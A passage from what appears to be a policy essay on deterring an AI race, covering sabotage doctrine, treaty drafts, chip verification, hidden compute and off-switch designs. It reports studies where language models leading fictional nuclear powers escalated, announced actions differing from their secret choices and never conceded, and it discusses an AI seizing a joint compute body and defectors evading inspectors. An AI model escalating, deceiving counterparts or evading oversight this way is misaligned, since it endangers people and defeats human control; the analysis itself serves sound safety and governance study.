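| Method | Cost to B | Chance that it works | How sure B must be | Chance after hardening | How sure B must then be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 20% | 10% | 1% | never worthwhile |
| Open cyberattack | 10 | 40% | 25% | 8% | never worthwhile |
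| Missile strike | 50 | 90% | 56% | 80% | 63% |

Hardening removes B's options short of war, so B does nothing while its suspicion grows from 10% to 60%, then goes to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that if AI projects resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM depends on the threat of missiles and becomes dangerously unstable. This is why MAIM's supporters ask states to leave their projects exposed, but a state that wants to win the race has a strong incentive to protect its own.

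Sabotage may also be too mild a punishment. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, pointed out in 2025 that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If the losses are equal, then C equals L in the earlier condition for deterrence, q ≥ (W − C)/(W − L), and the other states have to stop every attempt. Even if a failed attempt leaves the defector 10% worse off than compliance, with W = 1,000, C = 100 and L = 90, they have to stop about 99% of attempts.

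Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival slows its project down by protecting it from sabotage, and if it carries on under rising pressure, it reveals its intentions to other states, which can then justify harsher steps. This is a reasonable defence, but the milder steps give those states time and information, while the deterrent is mainly the risk of war that comes with the harsher ones.

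### Escalation, and two proposals to avoid it

The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than sabotage an American project, which would make their threat empty. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear instead that both sides would watch each other so nervously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The table of strike thresholds gives some support to both views, because the threat is weak early on and dangerously strong at the end.

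Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states would consider sabotage even without a doctrine, and that an agreed escalation ladder makes misunderstandings less likely. They are probably right that MAIM is safer than a race in which no state has said what it would attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that such a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. But the comparison leaves out social orders that reduce the fear of domination instead of managing the violence that fear causes.

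Experts disagree widely about how strong that fear will be. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would tempt a state to attack. Patell and Guest put Burdette's work at the low end of estimates of the danger and the work of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States show *restraint* by making it credible that it would not threaten other states' survival even if its AI allowed it to. Their argument relies on the fact that an adversary has to believe several things before it attacks. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, a 70% chance that A would get it first, and a 70% chance that A would then use it to crush B. B's overall chance of being crushed is 24.5%, which is above the 20% threshold at which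 it would attack. If A's assurances lower B's estimate that A would use the advantage to crush it to 50%, the overall chance falls to 17.5% and B waits.

Such assurances could include public promises, rules in AI systems that require respect for other states' sovereignty, and valuable assets that A would lose by attacking. But in Patell and Guest's game, an aggressive government sends the same signals as a peaceful one unless it, too, would rather fight early than give up the prize. Promises bind it only if it would lose more by breaking them than it would gain from domination, and a sincere government may change its mind or lose office after gaining the advantage.

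Other RAND researchers want states to make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that states promise not to attack each other's AI and also disperse and harden their computers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making AI systems and their infrastructure more resilient. Both proposals contradict MAIM's advice that states leave their projects exposed to sabotage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so no state will ever be able to impose its will on all the others. If he is right, a lone defector gains little and resilience is the better policy, but if he is wrong, nobody can stop a hardened project in time.

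### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If AI progress left states only days to decide, they might let AI systems assess the evidence or even choose the response. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence about how such systems might behave. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models lead fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

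In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an action. It then secretly chose from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war, and its choice could differ from what it had announced. Occasionally the program replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, and only that side knew this was an accident.

| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won, no deadline | Won, with deadline |
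|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack, and only 18% of the time after the use of nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

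The effect of deadlines matters most for MAIM, because a point of no return is a deadline. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Its rivals had learned to predict restraint and did not predict the change. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the other scenario details. In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted, but their instructions included a statement that the opportunity might not come again.

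In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on single decisions and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. These rates are lower than Payne's but don't contradict them, because each of Payne's games involves about 16 choices. If a model had an independent 8% chance of threatening or using nuclear weapons at each of 16 choices, it would do so at least once 74% of the time.

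The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

Neither study included a rival's AI project or the option to sabotage one, and the models were playing roles in a story. No people played Payne's games, so we can't tell whether human leaders would have done better. The results still count against letting such models run a deterrent. MAIM needs threats that make the other side back down and responses that the other side can predict, and these models provided neither. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) remarks that nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes, but expects AI to help with combat decisions lower on the escalation ladder. Seven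 of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but that promise doesn't cover a cyberattack on a data centre.

### What states would have to see and do, and who is left out

Each state would need to know where its rivals' large computers are, how much of their computing power goes into AI research, and how much of that research still depends on people. It would need to learn this early enough for sabotage to work before a rival's AI completes recursive self-improvement. It would also need inspectors or spies who rarely raise false alarms, since the game becomes peaceful only when guilty and innocent rivals look very different.

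To punish a rival, a state needs cyberweapons that work against the rival's current systems. Each use may reveal the flaw it exploited, so the state has to keep finding new flaws. It must also be willing to escalate if the cyberweapons fail. Two powers can't leave the punishment to anyone else, but when there are three or more, each may wait for another to take the risk, and the problem of second-order free riding returns.

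Most countries have no AI project that anyone would threaten and no means to sabotage someone else's. They would have to rely on one superpower to stop the other, based on evidence they could not check themselves. MAIM might save them from a single dominant state, but it would not protect them from the two superpowers acting together, or from what either did with AI just below the level that would trigger sabotage.

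A state with a weak AI programme can still be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A country in that position has nuclear weapons but may have no working means of sabotage, so the most extreme forms of escalation could be the only ones available to it.

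## States that agree on limits and verify them

Two states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects each have to guess what the other is building. They could instead agree on what neither may build, let each other check, and use force only if one of them breaks the agreement.

### Models of two states that race or hold back

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states have better reasons to hold back from a race to superintelligence than supporters of the race admit. These supporters assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. The paper argues that, if both assumptions are true, a race would invite preventive attacks, leave little time to learn how to control the AI, and give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. A state that wants above all to survive would then prefer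 joint restraint to winning. The paper illustrates this with the following payoffs for a state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State builds** | 2 | 1 |

This is a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back has an expected value of 10p and building has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so even fairly poor inspections could provide enough reassurance.

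The numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out states that want to expand, which are the hardest to restrain. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek only security. A government that wants to dominate and expects to control its AI might value building alone at 20 instead of 2. It would then build regardless of what it thought its rival was doing.

Even a cautious state may build superintelligence because it mistrusts a rival. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To prevent this, an agreement would have to bring the perceived chance of China building below 10%.

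*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models a race between two countries in which the type of game depends on the size of the prize and the danger. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated programme. One develops AGI first and gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which covers accidents, misuse and war. If only one accelerates, the other still has a probability x, below ½, of developing AGI first.

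If both hold back, each expects (A + B)/2. Accelerating alone is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium when

**(½ − x)(A − B) < c.**

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24. The countries are in a stag hunt if c is 40 and a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Grim trigger can then sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that accelerates has an advantage only until its rival responds. Suppose profits before AGI are the same whatever the countries do. A country that accelerates unnoticed gains 24 multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds, and it eventually bears c. If c is 10, restraint holds as long as that chance is below 10/24, or 42%. The rival can therefore take ten months to respond if AGI has a 5% chance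 of arriving each month, but only two if the chance is 20%. It would have less time if the head start persisted after it accelerated too, which this calculation assumes doesn't happen.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Joint cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, although repeated play helps in the other RAND model. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI and the spread of dangerous systems.

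Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a loss of control must look before a moratorium serves each state's own interest. In their model of a race between two states, winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if the superintelligence is uncontrolled. A state that races gains speed but has a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. The model also includes the capability gap between the states and a measure of uncertainty, σ.

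The table shows the smallest C at which a state pauses, calculated from their formulas. In the last two rows, the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused.

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | always | 1.4 |
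| Laggard, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, a joint pause is stable if each state thinks that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good (C ≥ 1.6). If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each would still race if the other did, so each must trust the other to pause. When one state has a clear lead and both put C at 2, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because pausing would almost guarantee the laggard's defeat.

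Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would raise C. But a pause in their model only means developing AI with the greatest possible care, and one state still wins in the end. Progress in safety can also make restraint harder, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. If racing carried a 5% risk of disaster instead of 15%, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

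The disagreement over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma is mostly about how large the shared danger is compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman think that anyone who believes in the prize should also believe in the danger. That argument is strong only while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so a lasting agreement has to restrain states that would gain by cheating.

### Two draft agreements

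In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that eventually covers the whole world. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the same two states slow AI down together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

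| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The size of training runs, and research that makes general AI more capable | The speed of AI progress, through a shared ceiling that both states raise together |
| How it counts chips | States locate existing chips, track new ones and put all large groups of chips in monitored sites | States locate about 98.5% of existing chips and send these and all new chips to audited data centres |
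| Who inspects | Coalition inspectors, alongside each state's intelligence services | Auditors from the other state, and anyone who reads the published research logs |
| What happens to a violator | Diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then action to disrupt its project | Diplomatic pressure, then destruction of the data centres built since the deal |
| How long it should last | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades | Roughly a decade |

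The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would prevent companies from repeating some runs they had completed by 2025. Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

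These limits would soon become ineffective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. They therefore want to ban the relevant research and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

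Plan A lets AI grow much more powerful, but under supervision. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that companies would keep training and selling models below the shared ceiling. In the mid-2030s, the two states would pause once AI matched the best human experts and use that AI to study how to control something smarter. Until then, most progress would come from adding chips, while the states tried to hold back better methods. Research data centres would publish their activity in real time. Each country, rather than a world regulator, would regulate its own companies.

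The main threat the plan relies on is *mutually assured compute destruction*. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describes two ways to make it work. New chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival state kept sending them codes. The two states could also build their new data centres near each other's territory, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then seize or destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

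Plan A has a time limit partly because arms agreements often fail. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Hidden chips and cheaper computing would also weaken the Plan A deal over time. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

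### How much hidden computing a defector would need

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If the same relation holds for small projects, one with a share h of the world's AI computing takes about

(1/h)^0.7

times as long as one that uses all of it. The next table uses this relation to find the share that a secret project would need.

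| Time needed with all the world's AI computing | Share needed to finish in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 37% | 10% | 4% |

Plan A estimates that it would miss about 1.5% of existing chips. If all the world's computing could build more powerful AI in one year, a secret project with that share would take about 19 years, which is consistent with the plan's estimate of more than a decade. If all the world's computing could do it in three months, the secret project would take less than five years.

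Kokotajlo points out that anyone who expects a small secret project to succeed quickly should expect the large open ones to succeed even faster. If the other parties discovered the secret project more than a few months before it succeeded, they could overtake it. Careful counting of chips can therefore allow a detection lag of years, far longer than companies could tolerate if they watched one another without an agreement. But the response would be a race to superintelligence, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

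The table also assumes that the secret project doesn't benefit from outside research. If published methods made its chips three times as productive every year, the 19 years would shrink to about three and a half. This is a serious problem for Plan A, since a defector could read the research logs too. The plan tries to slow progress in methods and rely on adding chips instead. One reader of its announcement thought this would fail, because researchers who can publish freely will probably find a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Both governments could then cheat with computers too small for inspectors to find.

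### What inspectors can find

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to locate chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, chips could report their location remotely, which would require fewer visits but depends on technology that Scher and colleagues call immature. They also warn that owners could refuse to install the necessary software on chips that inspectors hadn't found.

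Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the world's useful AI computing is in large data centres, which are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Inspectors also have to learn what the chips in a monitored data centre are doing, because running an existing model for customers is legal under both proposals, while training a stronger one may not be. Plan A estimates that equipment to distinguish training from running a model could be ready in one or two years and would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

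The frequency of checks also matters. Kokotajlo says that if auditors came once a month, a company could do whatever it liked until the next visit, or pass off forbidden work as safety research. With public logs, rival companies and governments could spot suspicious work almost immediately. But the logs help only if they are complete, and a defector would have a strong incentive to falsify them.

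Chips that are already missing are harder to deal with. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That was about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share expected to be missed under Plan A. Indictments and press reports accounted for fewer than half of the smuggled chips. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

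If China declared 700,000 smuggled chips, the United States could not rule out another 900,000, or about 4% of the world's stock in 2025. By the rough formula above, those would be enough to build superintelligence in about nine years if the whole stock could do it in one, or in a little over two years if the whole stock could do it in three months. An agreement would give inspectors access that American investigators don't have now, but the inspectors would still have to judge whether a declaration was complete. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists proving negative claims, such as that a country has no undeclared chips, among the main challenges.

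As factories make more chips, those hidden early become a smaller share of the total. This makes it easier for the other states to win if a race starts. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of hidden chips still matters, because a hidden project doesn't become less dangerous when others build more data centres.

A defector could also spread its training over many small sites. A thousand groups of 16 H100s, each within the MIRI limit, could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours if they lost no time exchanging data, but slow connections would make this take considerably longer. Ordinary computers are a less promising alternative. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concludes that a government could not secretly enlist 5–10% of all the computers in the world. Plan A suggests limiting the production of consumer hardware if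 it grows to about twice its current level, or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Large secret projects can continue for many years even when thousands of people know about them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons from 1975, but expanded its weapons programme anyway. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The convention did not provide for routine inspections.

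In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

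Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme, and one decisive whistleblower came forward after 14 years. If the staff averaged 30,000, that is one for every 420,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would produce one every 840 years. Rewards and offers of asylum might make people 100 times as likely to come forward, but the average wait would still be more than eight years, and longer if AI replaced some of the staff.

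The comparison is somewhat too pessimistic for AI, because biological weapons need no equivalent of a giant data centre and Soviet citizens could rarely leave or speak freely. But the Soviet case shows why an agreement should not count on an insider to reveal what inspectors have missed, and that evidence strong enough to arouse suspicion may be too weak to justify punishment.

### Inspections that reveal too much

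States may refuse inspections even if they intend to obey the limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the inspected state. An inspector who checks that a base has no forbidden missiles also learns where the permitted ones are. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and in the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War.

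For example, suppose a state would lose 10 units of value a year in an arms race. Inspections that catch half of all secret projects would expose military secrets worth 4 units a year, and inspections that catch 90% would expose secrets worth 12. If its rival would cheat unless it had a 90% chance of being caught, the state prefers the race, because the weaker inspections wouldn't stop the rival and the stronger ones would do the state more harm than the race.

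Katzke and Futerman think that limits on superintelligence would suffer less from this problem than limits on AI in general. They draw on later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which suggests that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military versions from its civilian ones and when the economy and armed forces don't depend on it. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, and the largest training sites look different from ordinary ones. Katzke and Futerman also suggest keeping these sites apart from the computers that run military AI.

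After AGI, the same chips could serve customers, plan military operations and train the next model, which would make these uses much harder to separate. Inspectors who watched almost all of the chips would learn a great deal about how the state's economy and armed forces worked. Devices that revealed only whether a site was following the rules would ease the problem, but both states would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them. That trust would be harder to establish if an AI could hack as well as the best humans.

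### Whether anyone would destroy the data centres

A state could also break the agreement openly. The MIRI draft leaves existing chips in use, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training AI on those chips. At the same assumed speed, a million H100s could complete a run a thousand times the limit in about 12 days. Building superintelligence would probably take more than one such run, but sanctions would still be too slow. Scher and colleagues accept that decommissioning the chips and their supply chain would be safer, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI.

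Plan A has a faster punishment, but it also allows computing to grow much faster. Forethought calculates that there would be about 100 times as much computing by 2033 as when the pause began, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Within that time, inspectors would have to discover the breach and the rival would have to destroy the defector's data centres. Even then, the defector might already have copied its new AI to a safe place.

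A punisher might also decide that responding would do it too much harm. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would presumably destroy China's. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy, to keep either side from rebuilding quickly. Suppose this exchange would do China 60 units of harm, American domination would do it 100, and the exchange would have a 70% chance of preventing domination. China should then act only if it is at least 86% sure that domination is otherwise coming, according to the condition for a preventive strike in the previous case. If the exchange would do China only 10 units of harm, 14% would be enough.

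Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Another suggestion is to limit the growth of computing and allow slow improvements in methods instead. States would then have more time to respond to a breach, but secret projects could more easily steal the new methods.

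Either draft would deter a state that would gain by cheating only if inspectors accounted for almost all chips from the start and watched how every large site used them. Inspectors would also have to report a breach while the other states could still stop it, which might mean within hours once computing had grown enough. Those states would need a way to disable the violator's chips without wrecking their own economies. Kill switches come closest to providing this, if the violator can't remove them.

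### Who keeps the lead

Even if inspections showed that both states were following the rules, the states could still argue over who should be ahead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that verification doesn't explain why either state would keep accepting the deal as their relative power changed. He adds that an American president can't simply order the changes Plan A needs, since companies own the data centres, and Congress and the courts would have a say.

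Forethought worries that Plan A could erode the American lead. China is behind in both chips and methods, and the plan would let it nearly catch up in chips and give it access to all published methods. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would have a much better chance of dominating than it has now. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

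Plan A proposes letting others catch up. Kokotajlo says that no company or country should be able to build an overwhelming lead, and that the threat of destroying new data centres would return everyone to roughly their old positions if the deal collapsed. Astral Codex Ten adds that China has a reason to sign because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. In the scenario, the states also agree to limit economic growth. Without limits, if the US and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the US economy would be about nine times as large after ten years.

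This answers the worry raised by Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the laggard races because a pause preserves the leader's advantage. But the more a deal gives the laggard, the less reason the leader has to accept it. The promise to restore the old balance also weakens the threat to destroy chips after a breach. Under Plan A, countries would keep some chips in storage, safe from that threat, roughly in proportion to what they owned before the deal. By Forethought's figures, destroying the rest in 2040 would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth. China would therefore have a strong reason not to punish an American breach this way, and the United States would know it.

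In the interview, Kokotajlo said he now thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that much Chinese progress copies American work, so slowing the United States would also slow China. Under this approach, the United States would not have to wait for a grand bargain, but the division of power would be left to later negotiations.

### The talks in late 2026

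The American and Chinese governments had begun to talk by then. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

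The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this promise. Such a promise would not limit how powerful an AI either country could build. The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the early steps in Scher and colleagues' staged plan, which starts with confidence-building and transparency and introduces the full restrictions later.

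## Enforcement by a joint body, a dominant power or a jointly built AI

Under a treaty, each state decides for itself whether to punish a breach, and when one occurs, it may decide that punishment would harm its own interests too much. The members of an order could instead give the job to an enforcer strong enough to stop any of them. The enforcer could be an institution they run together, a single power stronger than all the rest, or an AI they build for the purpose. All three would make defection much harder, but whoever captured the enforcer could dominate everyone else.

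### A joint body that holds most of the computers

The *Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy* would put most of the world's advanced AI computing under an international organisation. It extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, by giving states a few shared sites to watch and, if necessary, disable.

The organisation would start with the largest existing data centres and gradually concentrate computing in one or a few places far from cities. It would track new chips from the factory to those sites. AI researchers could use more than a set amount of computing only at those sites, and the limit would fall as better methods let them achieve more with fewer chips. The organisation would also monitor everything the AIs exchanged with the outside world, because a state could otherwise use a permitted AI to design weapons. Members would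 share the technology the AIs produced. Quotas would eventually divide computing among members, based more on population and need than on who leads today.

The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the coal and steel industries of six countries. France proposed it in May 1950, and it was operating by August 1952. A small executive ran it, national governments could block some decisions, and a parliament could dismiss the executive. But no member could have used coal to rule the others permanently. A closer precedent is the American proposal of 1946 for an international authority over all dangerous atomic work. It would have required the Soviet Union to accept inspections while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union refused.

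If a member broke the rules, the AI organisation could cut off that member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing. Heavier penalties would need more votes. Members could also act without the organisation. A minority of perhaps 30% could together switch off computers remotely, and a state with suitable missiles could destroy a site on its own.

A member that hid some chips would start far behind the joint project. A bigger danger is that a country might seize a site on its territory. Suppose five equal sites hold all the world's AI computing power. By the rough formula used earlier for secret projects, one site would take about three times as long as all five to build more powerful AI. The other members would therefore have about three years to respond if all five sites could do it in a year, but only about three months if all five could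 do it in a month. They would notice the seizure immediately, but the off-switches might no longer work once the host's engineers had access to the chips.

### How many members should hold the off-switch

The organisation's leaders, its staff or one of its AIs might take it over. The strategy guards against this by keeping the switches and missiles out of the organisation's control. To see what more switches would achieve, suppose that any one holder of a switch can shut everything down, and that each has a 70% chance of noticing a hidden takeover and using the switch in time. In an ordinary year, each holder also has a 2% chance of using it wrongly, by mistake or out of malice.

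| Holders | Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 18% |

Adding holders makes a hidden takeover harder but a wrongful shutdown easier. Requiring several holders to agree on a shutdown makes a wrongful one less likely. The chances with ten holders are as follows.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year |
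|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 5% | below 0.001% |
| 7 | 35% | practically 0 |

A threshold of three out of ten matches the 30% that the strategy suggests, and it does very well on both counts. But the table assumes that the holders succeed and fail independently. If there is a 5% chance that one flaw lets the insiders disable every switch, a takeover succeeds at least 5% of the time, however many holders there are. False alarms can also reach every holder at once. If a convincing one comes once a decade and each holder has a 40% chance of acting on it, at least three of the ten act 83% of the time, causing a wrongful shutdown about every 12 years. The holders would therefore need switches of different designs and separate sources of information. They could not rely on the organisation's own reports, because its captors would falsify them.

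The switch also gives members power over one another. If three votes are enough to use it, at least eight of the ten members would have to conspire to protect a forbidden project. But any three could demand a larger quota by threatening to turn off computers that every member's economy relies on.

Members could dismiss this enforcer's executive, and a large minority could impose a pause on AI development against the executive's wishes. If these powers failed, members would still have the switches that turn off the chips. Only some states have missiles, though, so members would be far from equal in an emergency. Leaving would be harder than correcting the enforcer, because a state that withdrew and kept its chips would look just like a defector, and the others would switch the chips off. A state could leave safely only by giving up advanced AI.

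### One power above all the others

A single power that nobody can match can also prevent a successful challenge. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligence could be a singleton. The joint organisation would become one if its members could no longer stop it.

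Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason why people might accept such concentrated power. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery would have been an example.

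The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- There is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

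Punishment cannot deter the last group, so the police would have to stop its members before they act. If one person in a million belonged to it, it would have about 8,000 members worldwide. If each tried once to destroy a city, the police would have to stop 99.99% of them to keep the expected number of successful attacks below one. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing cameras and microphones, with AI alerting officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

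Policing within countries would not stop a state that could win by striking first, and might make wars between states worse. Bostrom argues that preventing such a strike requires effective global governance. A world institution could ban the weapon, inspect every state and perhaps keep its own arsenal in case a state broke the ban. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of this danger, and a race to superintelligence could create it as long as building superintelligence requires huge data centres. If better methods let thousands of people build superintelligence on ordinary computers, the danger would be more like Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made from glass and a battery, and inspectors would have to watch people as well as data centres.

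Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he leaves others to weigh most of the arguments against surveillance and world government. The paper explains when extreme enforcement might be necessary, but does not show that AI will make it necessary.

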